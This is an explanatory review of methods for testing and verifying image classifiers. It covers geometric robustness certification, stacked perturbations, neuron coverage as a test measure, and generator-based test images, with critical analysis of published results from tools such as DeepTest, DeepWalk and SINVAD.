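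DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel and splits the range step by step. Cohen and colleagues, who want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft, developed Super-DeepG, which replaces these steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for many pixels at once. Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision. They report significant results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using networks that were not specially trained to resist geometric changes.

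Other methods make different compromises between speed and precision:

- *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bent lines, which fit the pixel curves more closely. Cohen and colleagues found this approach precise but hard to apply to large networks.
- Randomised methods handle larger datasets but give only probabilistic guarantees. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) warns that they can wrongly call a range safe.
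- *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) examines combinations of rotation, shift and scaling on large ImageNet classifiers.

GCERT (Yuan et al., 2023) avoids the curve by working in the latent space of an image generator. It reshapes this space so that moving in one direction continuously changes only one property, such as the angle. All copies within the permitted range then correspond to a straight segment. The verification program follows this segment through the generator and the classifier, treating them as one network.

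For geometric changes, GCERT describes the set of altered images about 60% more tightly than the best earlier methods. It also allows complete certification, meaning it can prove a network safe whenever the network is safe. The computation required grows polynomially with the network's width, whereas earlier complete methods, which handled only pixel-level changes, required exponential computation. GCERT can also cover changes that have no formula, such as opening or closing a person's eyes. But the proof applies to the images its generator produces, so if the generator draws a rotated object slightly wrong, the proof doesn't cover the correctly rotated photograph.

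Each of these proofs applies to a single seed image. A certificate for a photograph of a mug with its handle on the right can cover every rotation of up to 10 degrees, but the classifier may still misclassify the same mug as a cup when the handle is on the left.

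## Combining perturbations and the use of neuron coverage

The photographs a deployed classifier receives often have several faults at once. One may be slightly tilted and blurred and also rather dark, and a classifier that handles each fault separately may fail when they occur together. Testers therefore apply several perturbations to the same seed image. There are too many combinations to try them all, so most tools need a rule for which altered images to keep. Many use neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate.

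### How fast combinations multiply

DeepTest's seven simple changes have ten settings each, so a tester can make 70 altered copies of a seed image by applying one change. Applying two in a row, with repeats allowed, gives 70 × 70 = 4,900 ordered pairs, and applying three gives 343,000 triples. For 1,000 seeds, the triples would produce 343 million images, which a network processing 100 images per second would need about 40 days to classify.

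The order of the changes can affect the result. If a pixel has the value 40, doubling it and then adding 50 gives 130, but adding 50 and then doubling gives 180. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TestifAI* that three changes, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths, have 6³ = 216 combinations if order is ignored and 916 if it counts.

Software testers have long faced the same problem with programs that have many settings. They usually use combinatorial interaction testing, which assumes that most failures depend on only a few settings at a time. Suppose a tester can switch three changes on or off. Four of the eight possible tests are enough to include every on/off combination of any two changes. One test applies no changes, and the other three each apply a different pair. For seven changes with ten settings each, covering every pair of settings takes at least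 100 tests, compared with 10 million for all combinations. But each of those tests would apply all seven changes to the same picture, and few photographs would remain recognizable.

### DeepTest's greedy search

Tian and colleagues build combinations two changes at a time and use neuron coverage to decide which results to keep:

1. Put all the seeds on a stack, a list from which the program always takes the most recently added image.
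2. Take an image off the stack, empty the queue of successful changes and set the failure count to zero.
3. Take the next change from the queue, or pick one at random if the queue is empty. Pick another change at random, and choose random settings for both.
4. Apply both changes to the image and run the network on the result.
5. If coverage rises, save the new image as a test, put it on the stack and add both changes to the queue. Otherwise, add one to the failure count.
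6. Repeat from step 3 until the failure count reaches a limit, then go back to step 2. Stop when the stack is empty.

The queue gives priority to changes that have just raised coverage for the same image. Saved images go back on the stack, so changes accumulate, and an image has gone through six changes after three successful rounds. The procedure doesn't check whether the image still shows a usable road.

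The table shows the share of neurons activated by 100 seeds, by the 7,000 images made from them with single changes, and by the images from the guided search. Rambo consists of three networks and a final layer that combines their outputs.

| Network | Neurons | Seeds | Single changes | Guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur-CNN | 1,427 | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 2,500 | 25% | 41% | 51% |
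| Rambo-S1 | 1,625 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo-S2 | 3,801 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo-S3 | 13,473 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

For Chauffeur-CNN, the search produced only 254 images, but they covered more neurons than the 7,000 images with single changes. The five gains over the seed images range from 1% to 134% and average 75%, although Tian and colleagues put the improvement at around 100%. The table leaves out the part of Chauffeur that combines information from 100 consecutive frames, and single changes activated hardly any new neurons in that part.

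Higher coverage is useful only if it leads to errors or to more varied tests. Tian and colleagues report that coverage correlates with the steering angle, which they take as evidence of variety, but the correlation is 0.78 for Epoch and only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. It also doesn't show that coverage leads to errors, since a network could activate more neurons in left-hand bends without making more mistakes there. The next table uses their other results to compare coverage and errors more directly, listing the typical rise in activated neurons per seed and the errors that DeepTest counted at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03.

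| Change | Chauffeur-CNN, extra neurons | Chauffeur, errors | Epoch, extra neurons | Epoch, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | 113% | 0 | 398% | 0 |
| Brightness | 67% | 97 | 269% | 32 |
| Rotation | 134% | 0 | 193% | 13 |
| Contrast | 80% | 31 | 179% | 12 |
| Shift | 99% | 21 | 155% | 35 |
| Scaling | 0.7% | 0 | 93% | 10 |
| Blur | 28% | 3 | 21% | 27 |

For Epoch, shear raised coverage most and produced no errors, while blur raised it least and produced 27 errors. DeepTest's ε filter may have excluded the strong shears, which could explain part of this. Even so, the figures give a tester no reason to prefer the changes that raise coverage most.

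The errors from the guided search are also hard to interpret. Raising the tolerance from λ = 1 to λ = 10 nearly eliminated the errors from single changes, but cut those from guided combinations only from 1,148 to 597. The networks' steering on the combined images was therefore often very far from the seed's angle. Either the combinations exposed severe faults, or they altered the road so much that the seed's angle no longer applied. Tian and colleagues could not use their filter to separate the two cases because it works only on single changes.

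### What stacking does to an image

Perturbations that are harmless separately can ruin an image when combined. DeepTest's search may pick scaling twice, and two sixfold enlargements magnify the image 36 times in width and height, leaving less than a thousandth of the seed image in view. Its strongest contrast setting turns pixel values above 85 white, and its strongest brightness setting turns those above 155 white. Applying the contrast change and then the brightness change turns everything above 51 white. Two rotations of 30 degrees can tilt the road by 60 degrees. Each interpolation also blurs the image slightly.

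If each change leaves 95% of images valid, and the damage from one change is independent of the damage from the others, then about 74% of images (0.95⁶) are still valid after six changes. The real share may be lower because, for example, brightness and contrast changes push pixel values towards the same limit.

This is why DeepHunter allows only one affine transformation per image. *DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) adopts a similar limit for the same reason. It first changes an image's contrast, brightness, blur and sharpness and adds random noise. It then makes four copies of the result and shifts one, scales one, shears one and rotates one, so each set of parameters yields five images. Ben Braiek and Khomh also set the range of every parameter by hand and reject images whose structural similarity to the seed is too low.

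Limiting the number of affine transformations is a crude safeguard, because one enlargement by a factor of six damages an image more than a 2-degree rotation followed by a 3-pixel shift. A tester could instead multiply the matrices of all the affine transformations together and check whether the combined rotation, scale and shift stay within the permitted ranges. Applying the combined matrix once would also avoid repeated interpolation.

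### Predicting the effect of three or four changes

Arif and colleagues run fewer tests by testing only single changes and pairs and predicting the results for the other combinations. With three changes at five strengths, they test the unaltered images, 15 single changes and 75 pairs, then predict the results for the 125 triples. Each test applies one combination to a whole set of labelled images and records the network's accuracy.

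If the changes acted independently, a network's accuracy under all of them would be the product of its accuracies under each one. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. But the network may misclassify the same difficult images under every change, which would make the combined accuracy higher than the product. Changes can also interact, as when blur removes part of the noise. Multiplication also counts the network's ordinary errors more than once. For a network that is right on 80% of unaltered images, multiplication would give 51% accuracy under three changes that have no effect, instead of 80%.

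Arif and colleagues therefore train a random forest of 100 decision trees on the measured results to learn how the changes interact. They test it on four image tasks and one text task. In one of the image tasks, YOLOv11, a recent object detector, finds objects in road scenes altered by DeepTest's shifts, scalings, and contrast and brightness changes.

Over 90% of the estimates were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, but this figure includes the 91 combinations the forest was trained on. If all of those were within 0.1, the share among the 125 triples could be as low as 83%. In the region where all three changes had a strength of at least 3, the estimates were off by at most 0.109 on average. Estimates this accurate can show a tester which conditions to investigate, but an error of 10 percentage points is too large for a safety case.

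The method saved 58% of the network runs. Stopping each test once its accuracy estimate had settled increased the saving to 62–83% on the image tasks. Testing low-order combinations first also gave better predictions than testing the same number of randomly chosen combinations. The approach fails if three changes together cause a problem that no pair of them reveals, so Arif and colleagues recommend measuring some triples when a tester suspects this.

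They leave it to domain experts to choose changes that keep the images valid, but they also tried to predict validity using Kernel Inception Distance (KID). KID uses a trained image network to compare a set of altered images with the unaltered set, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. For road scenes, they judged by eye that images with a KID of up to about 0.06 were generally valid.

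The number of perturbations was a poor guide to how badly they degraded an image. Two versions of a road scene had the same total perturbation strength of 10, but the one with four perturbations had a KID of about 0.04 and probably counted as valid, while the one with three had a KID of 0.088 and probably didn't. KID also has limits, since combinations with the same KID on CIFAR-10 included both recognisable and unrecognisable images.

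### Counting failing changes instead of failing images

When a tool reports 5,000 misclassified images, thousands of them may show the same weakness. In *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024), Yuan, Wang and Su investigated how often this happens. For each of eight networks, they assembled 1,988 image changes that could each cause errors. Nine were simple pixel-level, blur and geometric changes, 35 altered the weather or artistic style, and 1,944 were edits made with image generators, such as turning a face or opening a mouth.

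On ResNet, a widely used image classifier, searches found fewer failing images as the number of available changes rose from 10 to 1,000, although the researchers had expected them to find more. The correlation between the number of available changes and the number of failing images was between −0.93 and −0.98 for the five guided methods and −0.96 for random selection. For the networks they discuss in detail, most of the fall came at the start, and the number of failing images was roughly stable once a few hundred changes were available.

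This happens because guided searches accumulate changes. They keep an image that raises coverage, even if the network still classifies it correctly, and alter it again later. Repeated brightening can eventually cause an error this way, but a partly brightened image may be no closer to being misclassified when the next change is a rotation.

The searches also got stuck on changes that had already caused errors. Even after 10,000 rounds, they kept producing new failing images with those changes and had not found all the others that could cause errors. This problem was especially bad for the methods that found the most failing images. Yuan and colleagues solved it by dropping each change once it had caused an error. In most cases, the search then found every harmful change in fewer than two rounds per change.

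The result of testing under this approach is the number of different changes that cause errors. A tester who uses only the three simple families learns little from this number, because all nine simple changes caused errors on every network. Recording the weakest setting at which each change causes an error would be more informative.

The way errors are counted also matters when developers use failing images for further training. Yuan and colleagues found that such training made the networks worse at handling about 30% of the changes, because it was dominated by changes that had produced many failing images and neglected those that had produced few. Before training, the most harmful change caused errors in 81% of random attempts, averaged over the eight networks. This figure rose to 93% after ordinary training on all the failing images, but fell to 62% when they gave every change equal weight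 instead.

### Invalid images activate neurons too

A more basic weakness of neuron coverage as a measure of test quality is that invalid images can also raise it. Dola and colleagues measured the size of this effect using the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic that they had sorted with DAIV. The tests were for four classifiers of handwritten digits and four of house numbers.

They compared the valid and invalid tests on neuron coverage and three refinements of it. One refinement divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into 100 intervals and counts how many the tests reach. The other two count outputs that fall outside this range. Across eight classifiers, three tools and four measures, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the valid ones in 72% of the 96 comparisons.

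That percentage overstates the problem. DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so in its 32 comparisons the coverage of invalid tests could not be lower than that of valid ones. In the other 64, the published tables show that invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of valid ones 38 times (59%), including nine ties. The groups also differed in size, and a larger group has more chances to activate a neuron. On one digit classifier, for example, fewer than 1% of DLFuzz's tests were invalid, and they reached 48% coverage, compared with 72% for the valid tests.

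Dola and colleagues compared the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images from each tool on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier with 52 neurons. DLFuzz's valid images activated 24 neurons and its invalid ones 23. DeepXplore's valid images activated 36 and its invalid ones 35, but the two groups together activated 42, so keeping the invalid images would have increased coverage. A tester who looked only at coverage could not have told the valid groups from the invalid ones.

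### Does higher coverage go with better tests?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage deliberately and measured how the tests changed. They started from two standard attacks, which search for small changes to pixel values that make a network fail. To these they added a penalty for uneven activity within a layer. If a neuron accounts for the share pᵢ of the activity in a layer of n neurons, the penalty is

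Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ)

The penalty is 0 when four neurons are equally active and 0.45 when their shares of the activity are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Reducing the penalty therefore spreads activity to quiet neurons, which tends to raise coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each by varying the penalty weight and attack settings. They used four classifiers for digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two steering networks. For each network and attack, they correlated coverage at four activation thresholds with three qualities of the tests. They called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7.

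| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They measured naturalness with two scores developed for image generators and left out the digits because those scores are unsuitable for them. One score measures how confidently an image network assigns each picture to a single class and how many classes it finds across the set. The other compares the network's responses to the altered and original pictures.

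The results for naturalness are the most consistent. Most correlations between coverage and errors were weak, and their sign could depend on the threshold. On one digit classifier, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. This suggests that coverage has no stable relationship with errors.

Part of the negative relationship comes from the experiment's design, because the penalty competes with the attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the penalty to 35% at its highest weight. Tools that maximise coverage and errors together may face the same conflict. The attacks only altered pixel values, so the experiment doesn't show whether coverage would be a better guide for rotations or blurs. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

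### Measuring diversity instead

Testers can also measure how varied the images or the network's predictions are, without counting neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the variety of predictions using evenness, the entropy of the predicted labels divided by its largest possible value. With ten classes, evenness is 1 if the network predicts each class equally often, 0 if it always predicts the same one, and 0.30 if it divides its predictions equally between two. They found that raising neuron coverage could make predictions less varied by pushing them towards particular classes.

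A tester can measure how different the test images are from one another by representing each as a feature vector scaled to unit length. For two images whose vectors have cosine similarity s, the measure is 1 − s², which is about 0.02 for near-copies with s = 0.99 and 0.75 for images with s = 0.5. For larger sets, it is the determinant of the matrix of pairwise cosine similarities. A set of near-copies scores close to zero even if it activates many neurons.

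Diversity scores, like coverage, can be high for random static, so a tester has to remove invalid images first. They can also be high when many images expose the same fault. Yuan and colleagues point out that the usual scores compare individual images, so applying one harmful change to many different seeds can raise the score.

They also tested two methods that select the altered images for which the classifier's internal responses differ most from its responses to the seed. For these methods, the number of failing images had almost no correlation with the number of changes available (−0.09 to 0.14), so a large number of failures did not mean that the selection had explored many kinds of change.

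### Coverage as a search guide

Coverage can still help decide which image to alter next. The network has to process each image anyway, so recording its activations adds little computation, and measuring coverage needs no labels. A neuron that stays inactive throughout testing also indicates a part of the network that the tests have not exercised. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, guided searches found more failing images than random selection did, and coverage based on the distribution of neuron outputs was one of the two most effective guides. In the earlier comparison, TensorFuzz's guided search also did better than random noise.

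DeepEvolution shows both the promise of the idea and the difficulty of proving it. The tool treats the settings of all its changes as one list of numbers and improves a population of ten such lists over ten generations. It scores each list by

0.1 × (neurons the seed did not activate) + 1.0 × (neurons no earlier test activated)

Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven search algorithms. With 50 handwritten digits as seeds, the algorithms raised coverage from 45% to between 87% and 95% and found between 378 and 1,702 errors. Six of the seven had almost the same rank for coverage as for errors. The seventh had the highest coverage but the second-fewest errors. With twice as many seeds, the algorithms found roughly twice as many errors or more, but coverage rose by less than 4 percentage points.

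Ben Braiek and Khomh also looked for digits on which a network and a less precise copy of it disagreed. From 50 seeds, DeepEvolution's seven algorithms found between 24 and 71 such images, while TensorFuzz found 8 with the same number of tests. But TensorFuzz only adds noise, so DeepEvolution's wider choice of changes may account for the difference. They did not report a search with the same changes and no coverage score, which would have settled the question.

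Coverage works better as a guide if the search also accounts for validity. Dola and colleagues added a term to DeepXplore's objective that rewards images resembling the training data, as measured with the generative model in DAIV. With 200 seeds per dataset, the modified tool produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. Its valid tests covered about as many neurons as the original tool's, or more, and the average time to produce one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Because the study used the same model to guide the search and assess the results, some images counted as valid may not look valid to a person.

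## Perturbed images compared with images from learned generators

A learned generator can make changes that pixel-level, affine and convolutional perturbations cannot, such as showing a sitting dog standing up, because it generates a new image instead of altering an existing one. But it can also change the part of the image that determines the label, so its images need at least as much checking as perturbed photographs do.

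### Making a test by moving a point

A generator turns a point in its latent space into an image, and nearby points usually produce similar images. If the point consists of the length and angle of a handwritten 1, as in the earlier example, changing the angle tilts the digit and changes all the affected pixels together. Real generators use dozens or hundreds of numbers, most of which have no such simple meaning.

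A testing tool starts from a point whose image the classifier labels correctly, then repeatedly moves the point and runs the classifier on the new image until the label changes. SINVAD, one of the earlier tools of this kind, adds a random value from a standard normal distribution to one of the point's coordinates at a time. It favours moves that make an error more likely or that produce unusual responses inside the classifier.

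To start from a real photograph x, the tool has to find a point z whose image G(z) looks like x. It adjusts z step by step until the distance between x and G(z) is small enough. The starting image is therefore an approximate copy of the photograph.

A short move produces a near-copy of the starting image, while a long one changes more of it and may turn a 5 into a 3.

### How people judged the tests from five tools

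Riccio and Tonella used human judges to compare five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of a seed image. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the method Dunn and colleagues used to expose planted faults, create images with learned generators. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the control points of its curves and turns the drawing back into pixels.

Each tool made 100 test images showing a handwritten 5 (MNIST) and 100 showing a 5 in a house-number photograph (SVHN). Each also made 20 showing a pizza (ImageNet), except DeepJanus, because Riccio and Tonella found no suitable drawing model for complex photographs. The classifier's answer differed from the intended label for all 1,080 images.

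Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two assessors looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or "not a digit". For pizzas, they chose "pizza", the classifier's answer, another real object or no real object. Each survey contained one very easy image, and Riccio and Tonella accepted answers only from people who got it right. They discarded images when the two assessors disagreed about validity.

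In the table, "valid" is the percentage of the remaining images that both assessors considered valid, and "label kept" is the percentage of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Tool | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept | Pizza, valid | Pizza, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
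| SINVAD | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

DLFuzz's faint noise left at least 96% of images valid on every dataset. SINVAD's house numbers were 90% valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5; one, for example, had become a convincing 1.

An image demonstrates a real error only if it is valid and keeps its label. Among 100 house-number tests per tool, 41 from DeepXplore met both conditions, compared with 35 from DLFuzz, 28 from Feature Perturbations, 6 from SINVAD and 4 from DeepJanus. These counts follow from the published percentages and the numbers of images on which the assessors agreed. On handwritten digits, DLFuzz had 98 such tests, DeepJanus 89, SINVAD 56 and Feature Perturbations 50.

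The search partly explains the low figures for generators, because it favours images whose true label has changed, as it does with DLFuzz. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found a related effect, in which tests made for a good network were more likely to be invalid than tests made for a poor one.

Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range observed during training, but SINVAD does not. Riccio and Tonella think this difference explains why SINVAD did badly on pizza images, although both tools used BigGAN there. The assessors disagreed about ten of SINVAD's 20 pizza images and rejected four of the other ten, some of which were jumbles of unrelated textures. The two automatic validators in the study accepted all of them.

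DeepJanus shows how much the method of representing an image matters. A line drawing captures almost everything in an MNIST digit, which is a white stroke on black. The same method turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines that people often couldn't read. Pixel-level tools had failures too. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seed images almost entirely white or black.

The samples are small, especially for pizzas. Even if all 20 images from a tool are valid, the 95% lower bound on the true share is only about 86%. For SINVAD's six valid pizzas out of ten, the 95% interval is 26% to 88%. Chance cannot explain SINVAD's result on house numbers, where only 6 of 67 valid images kept their label. But the study used only one class per dataset, and a 5 may be easier or harder to turn into another digit than a 0. None of the five tools rotates or blurs images, so the results compare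 generators only with pixel-level changes.

### DeepWalk against tools that alter photographs

Yuan and colleagues compared DeepWalk, the generator-based tool they introduced in their work on manifolds, with DeepHunter, TensorFuzz, DeepTest and DeepSmart. Their tests included affine and convolutional changes. DeepSmart divides an image into nine regions and alters one at a time.

DeepWalk uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator and a second network that tries to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, and the two improve by competing. The method has four parts:

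1. DeepWalk trains one generator on all classes but gives each class its own settings. At several layers, the generator rescales each value v to γ(v − mean)/√variance + μ, and the numbers γ and μ depend on the class. The point can then move while the class setting stays the same.
2. It finds the point for each seed image, using 120 numbers per image for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
3. It first tries random points. When a new image achieves the search goal, such as higher neuron coverage, DeepWalk records the position and uses the pattern of successful positions to choose later moves. It gradually relies more on this pattern, up to 80% of the time.
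4. It rejects a point if tiny moves around it change the picture more strongly than they do around any seed, because such points are more likely to lie between valid images. Fewer than 1% of new images fail this check.

Yuan and colleagues tested five network designs on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 128 × 128 pixels. Each tool ran for four hours per CIFAR-10 network and six hours per ImageNet network, and all tools used the networks' training images as seeds.

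Without clipping, 41% of the altered ImageNet images from DeepTest had pixel values outside the permissible range of 0 to 255, as did 54% from TensorFuzz and 77% from each of DeepHunter and DeepSmart. The networks still processed these images. On one CIFAR-10 network, removing such images reduced DeepHunter's error count from 18,371 to 7,446 when the search used a coverage measure based on the distribution of neuron outputs.

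This is a programming fault, not a weakness of altering photographs. Common image software clips the values automatically when it saves a file, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping easily fixes the fault. They excluded the faulty images from the later comparisons instead of clipping them and rerunning the network, which may have removed many of the rival tools' usable tests.

The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet after this exclusion, with neuron coverage guiding the search. The last column gives the network's accuracy after further training on each tool's failing images.

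| Tool | Neuron coverage | Failing images | Different wrong answers | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 59.7% | – | – | 76.2% (before retraining) |
| DeepWalk | 66.9% | 19,679 | 849 | 83.3% |
| DeepHunter | 62.5% | 7,455 | 691 | 78.9% |
| TensorFuzz | 60.1% | 783 | 297 | 78.3% |
| DeepSmart | 60.7% | 3,963 | 524 | 72.9% |
| DeepTest | 60.4% | 614 | 306 | 72.2% |

DeepWalk also had the highest neuron coverage on the other nine networks, but the figures for one of them, VGG16 on ImageNet, look unreliable. The seeds alone covered 86% of its neurons, and adding images to the seeds cannot reduce coverage, yet the published coverage for the four other methods is between 76% and 82%.

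The network wrongly chose 849 of its 1,000 possible labels at least once on DeepWalk's images. The seeds came from only 100 classes, so this doesn't mean that DeepWalk found faults in 849 kinds of object. DeepWalk also had 25 times as many failing images as TensorFuzz, which gave it far more chances to collect different wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, several tools covered all ten classes, and DeepWalk's wrong answers were spread most evenly.

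### Realism scores and retraining

Yuan and colleagues considered it impractical to inspect so many images by hand, so they used two scores similar to those in the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues. DeepWalk had an inception score of 33.9, while the other methods scored between 10.5 and 23.2 (higher is better). The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the new images with the seeds, was 54 for DeepWalk and between 67 and 120 for the other methods (lower is better).

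These scores suggest that DeepWalk's images look more like photographs as a group, although Yuan and colleagues note that the images' backgrounds are relatively blurry. The comparison somewhat favours DeepWalk, because a GAN learns to imitate the reference images. The scores also don't measure whether individual images kept their labels, although Yuan and colleagues interpret them that way. If a generator turned half the cats into convincing dogs and half the dogs into convincing cats, both scores could still be excellent.

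Retraining gives better evidence about the labels, because a network trained on many wrongly labelled images should get worse. Training on DeepWalk's images raised accuracy from 76.2% to 83.3% on ImageNet and from 93.8% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10. DeepWalk had produced more images than the other methods, so Yuan and colleagues also trained on a random 7,000 of its ImageNet images, about as many as DeepHunter had found. Accuracy still reached 80.8%, compared with 78.9% after training on DeepHunter's images. Training on DeepSmart's and DeepTest's images made the network worse.

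Some of the large gain on ImageNet could come from the extra training itself. Checking this requires a control experiment with the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs, which the published table lacks. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, since Yuan and colleagues report that further training on the original images no longer helped, but the gain there was only 0.3 percentage points.

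They were also testing their own tool and chose the settings for its rivals. Their results for "DeepTest" describe a modified version, which rejected an altered image if its mean squared error exceeded 1,000. DeepTest's own filter instead compares the network's prediction errors before and after a change. If the pixel values in a photograph have a standard deviation of 50, a shift large enough to make old and new pixels unrelated produces an error of about 2 × 50² = 5,000, so the modified filter would reject the image even though its content is intact. Yet some badly distorted pictures passed the modified filter after several affine changes.

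Another result suggests that much of DeepWalk's success comes from generating new images. Without the step that learns from successful moves, DeepWalk moved randomly through a good generator and found 7,337 failing images on ResNet50, almost as many as the 7,455 found by the guided search of DeepHunter, its best rival.

The added variety can make a seed's label invalid, as DeepWalk's street scenes show. The tool changed the colour of cars and the buildings in the background, but it also changed the direction of the road, so the seed's steering angle no longer applied. Yuan and colleagues therefore had to count disagreements between three steering networks, as in DeepXplore. They found 15,547 disagreements, compared with 2,375 for DeepRoad's rain and 2,213 for its snow.

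### A naturalness score that rewards staying close

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four tools by other researchers. DeepHunter makes pixel-level and geometric changes. DeepFault identifies neurons that tend to be active when the network errs, then alters pixels to excite them. SINVAD generates images with a VAE. AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce a pattern that it adds to the seed image. Mzoughi and colleagues classify AdvGAN as generative, but its tests are pixel-level changes, so SINVAD is the only one of the four that generates new images.

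The experiments used ten groups of 100 correctly classified seeds from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a tool caused at least one error, followed by the average LPIPS distance between the test images and their seeds.

| Tool | MNIST, errors | MNIST, distance | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, distance | ImageNet, errors | ImageNet, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
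| DeepHunter | 71% | 0.45 | 72% | 0.23 | 34% | 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1% | 0.17 | 90% | 0.61 | 43% | 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99% | 0.12 | 84% | 0.29 | 32% | 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89% | 0.29 | 52% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.94 |

Mzoughi and colleagues interpret a low LPIPS distance as naturalness, although LPIPS only measures how close an image is to its seed. DeepHunter's poor score on MNIST may therefore come from harmless geometric changes as well as from damaged digits. A tool like SINVAD, which is meant to produce new images, gets a worse score when it succeeds in making images that differ from the seed.

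SINVAD failed on ImageNet. Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its VAE to larger photographs, and some of the output was plain black. SINVAD still caused errors for 100% of the seeds, the best result in the table, because any label a classifier gives a black image is wrong. An error rate therefore means little unless invalid images are removed first.

Their measure of diversity, the standard deviation of the size of the pixel changes, is also limited. Copies of one photograph with weak, medium and strong noise count as diverse, while pictures of a dog sitting, standing and running would score zero if they all differed from their seeds by the same amount.

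The study is more informative about the effort each tool requires. DeepHunter caused at least one error for 72% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only 6% of the images it generated were misclassified. On ImageNet, only 2.3% were misclassified, and DeepHunter took 18 minutes per image, compared with 9 for SINVAD and 1 for AdvGAN. Most of DeepHunter's time goes into its coverage-guided search, so a tester who only rotates or blurs images avoids most of this time.

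### Can one latent space hold a thousand classes?

Yuan and colleagues left SINVAD and a related generator-based method out of their measurements because both produced only meaningless blocks of colour on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argue that this failure is unavoidable when a generator maps many classes into a single latent space.

The reason is that the image changes gradually as the point moves. If one point produces a car and another produces a cat, the points on the way between them include some that produce neither. Adding more classes creates more of these in-between areas. Yuan and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem about GANs to put a ceiling on α, the share of generated images that are valid:

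α ≤ exp(−(D/2L) · √(2 ln(Kβ)))

Here K is the number of separate class regions, β is the share of them that the tests cover, and D is the smallest distance between two regions. L is the upper limit on how much the generator can stretch distances, so the image can change abruptly when L is large. The theorem assumes the tool draws its points from a normal distribution.

The maximum share of images that can be valid falls as β rises and the images become more varied. With D/2L = 1 and tests that cover every class, at most 12% of images can be valid with 10 classes and at most 2.4% with 1,000. If D/2L is 0.1, the maximums are 81% and 69%. The number of classes therefore matters less than the ratio of D to L.

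Yuan and colleagues argue that D is large for ImageNet because cars and dogs have little in common, whereas all MNIST digits are white strokes on black. But a generator with a large L can switch from one class to another within a tiny part of the latent space, so that few points produce meaningless images. The formula allows such a generator, so having a thousand classes doesn't by itself mean that most images generated for ImageNet must be invalid.

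When the generator is given the class, K is close to 1, so the logarithm is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 100%. This is why DeepWalk uses separate settings for each class.

The experiments with SINVAD only partly fit this account. The black images that Mzoughi and colleagues obtained with a VAE support the claim that the original method fails on varied photographs. But when Riccio and Tonella used BigGAN, which receives a class label, some of the pizza images from SINVAD were valid, as were all of those from Feature Perturbations. Either the better generator or the class label could explain the improvement.

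### Tests from diffusion models

Newer tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. Yuan and colleagues had rejected these models because training one can require billions of images, and a developer with that many could test the classifier on them directly. Testers can now use a generator that someone else has trained instead, although they may not find one for a specialised field such as medical imaging.

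Weissl and colleagues do this in HyNeA. Their tool first generates an ordinary image from noise, for example a goldfish. It then attaches a trainable copy of parts of the generator to the original, which stays unchanged. The copy initially has no effect. Over as many as 2,500 steps, HyNeA adjusts it to reduce the sum of two quantities:

distance between the new and the first image + cross-entropy for the chosen wrong class

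The cross-entropy is low when the classifier is confident in the chosen wrong class, such as "tiger shark". The distance term keeps the goldfish image from changing too much. HyNeA starts from scratch for each test, so it doesn't need a set of known failures to learn from.

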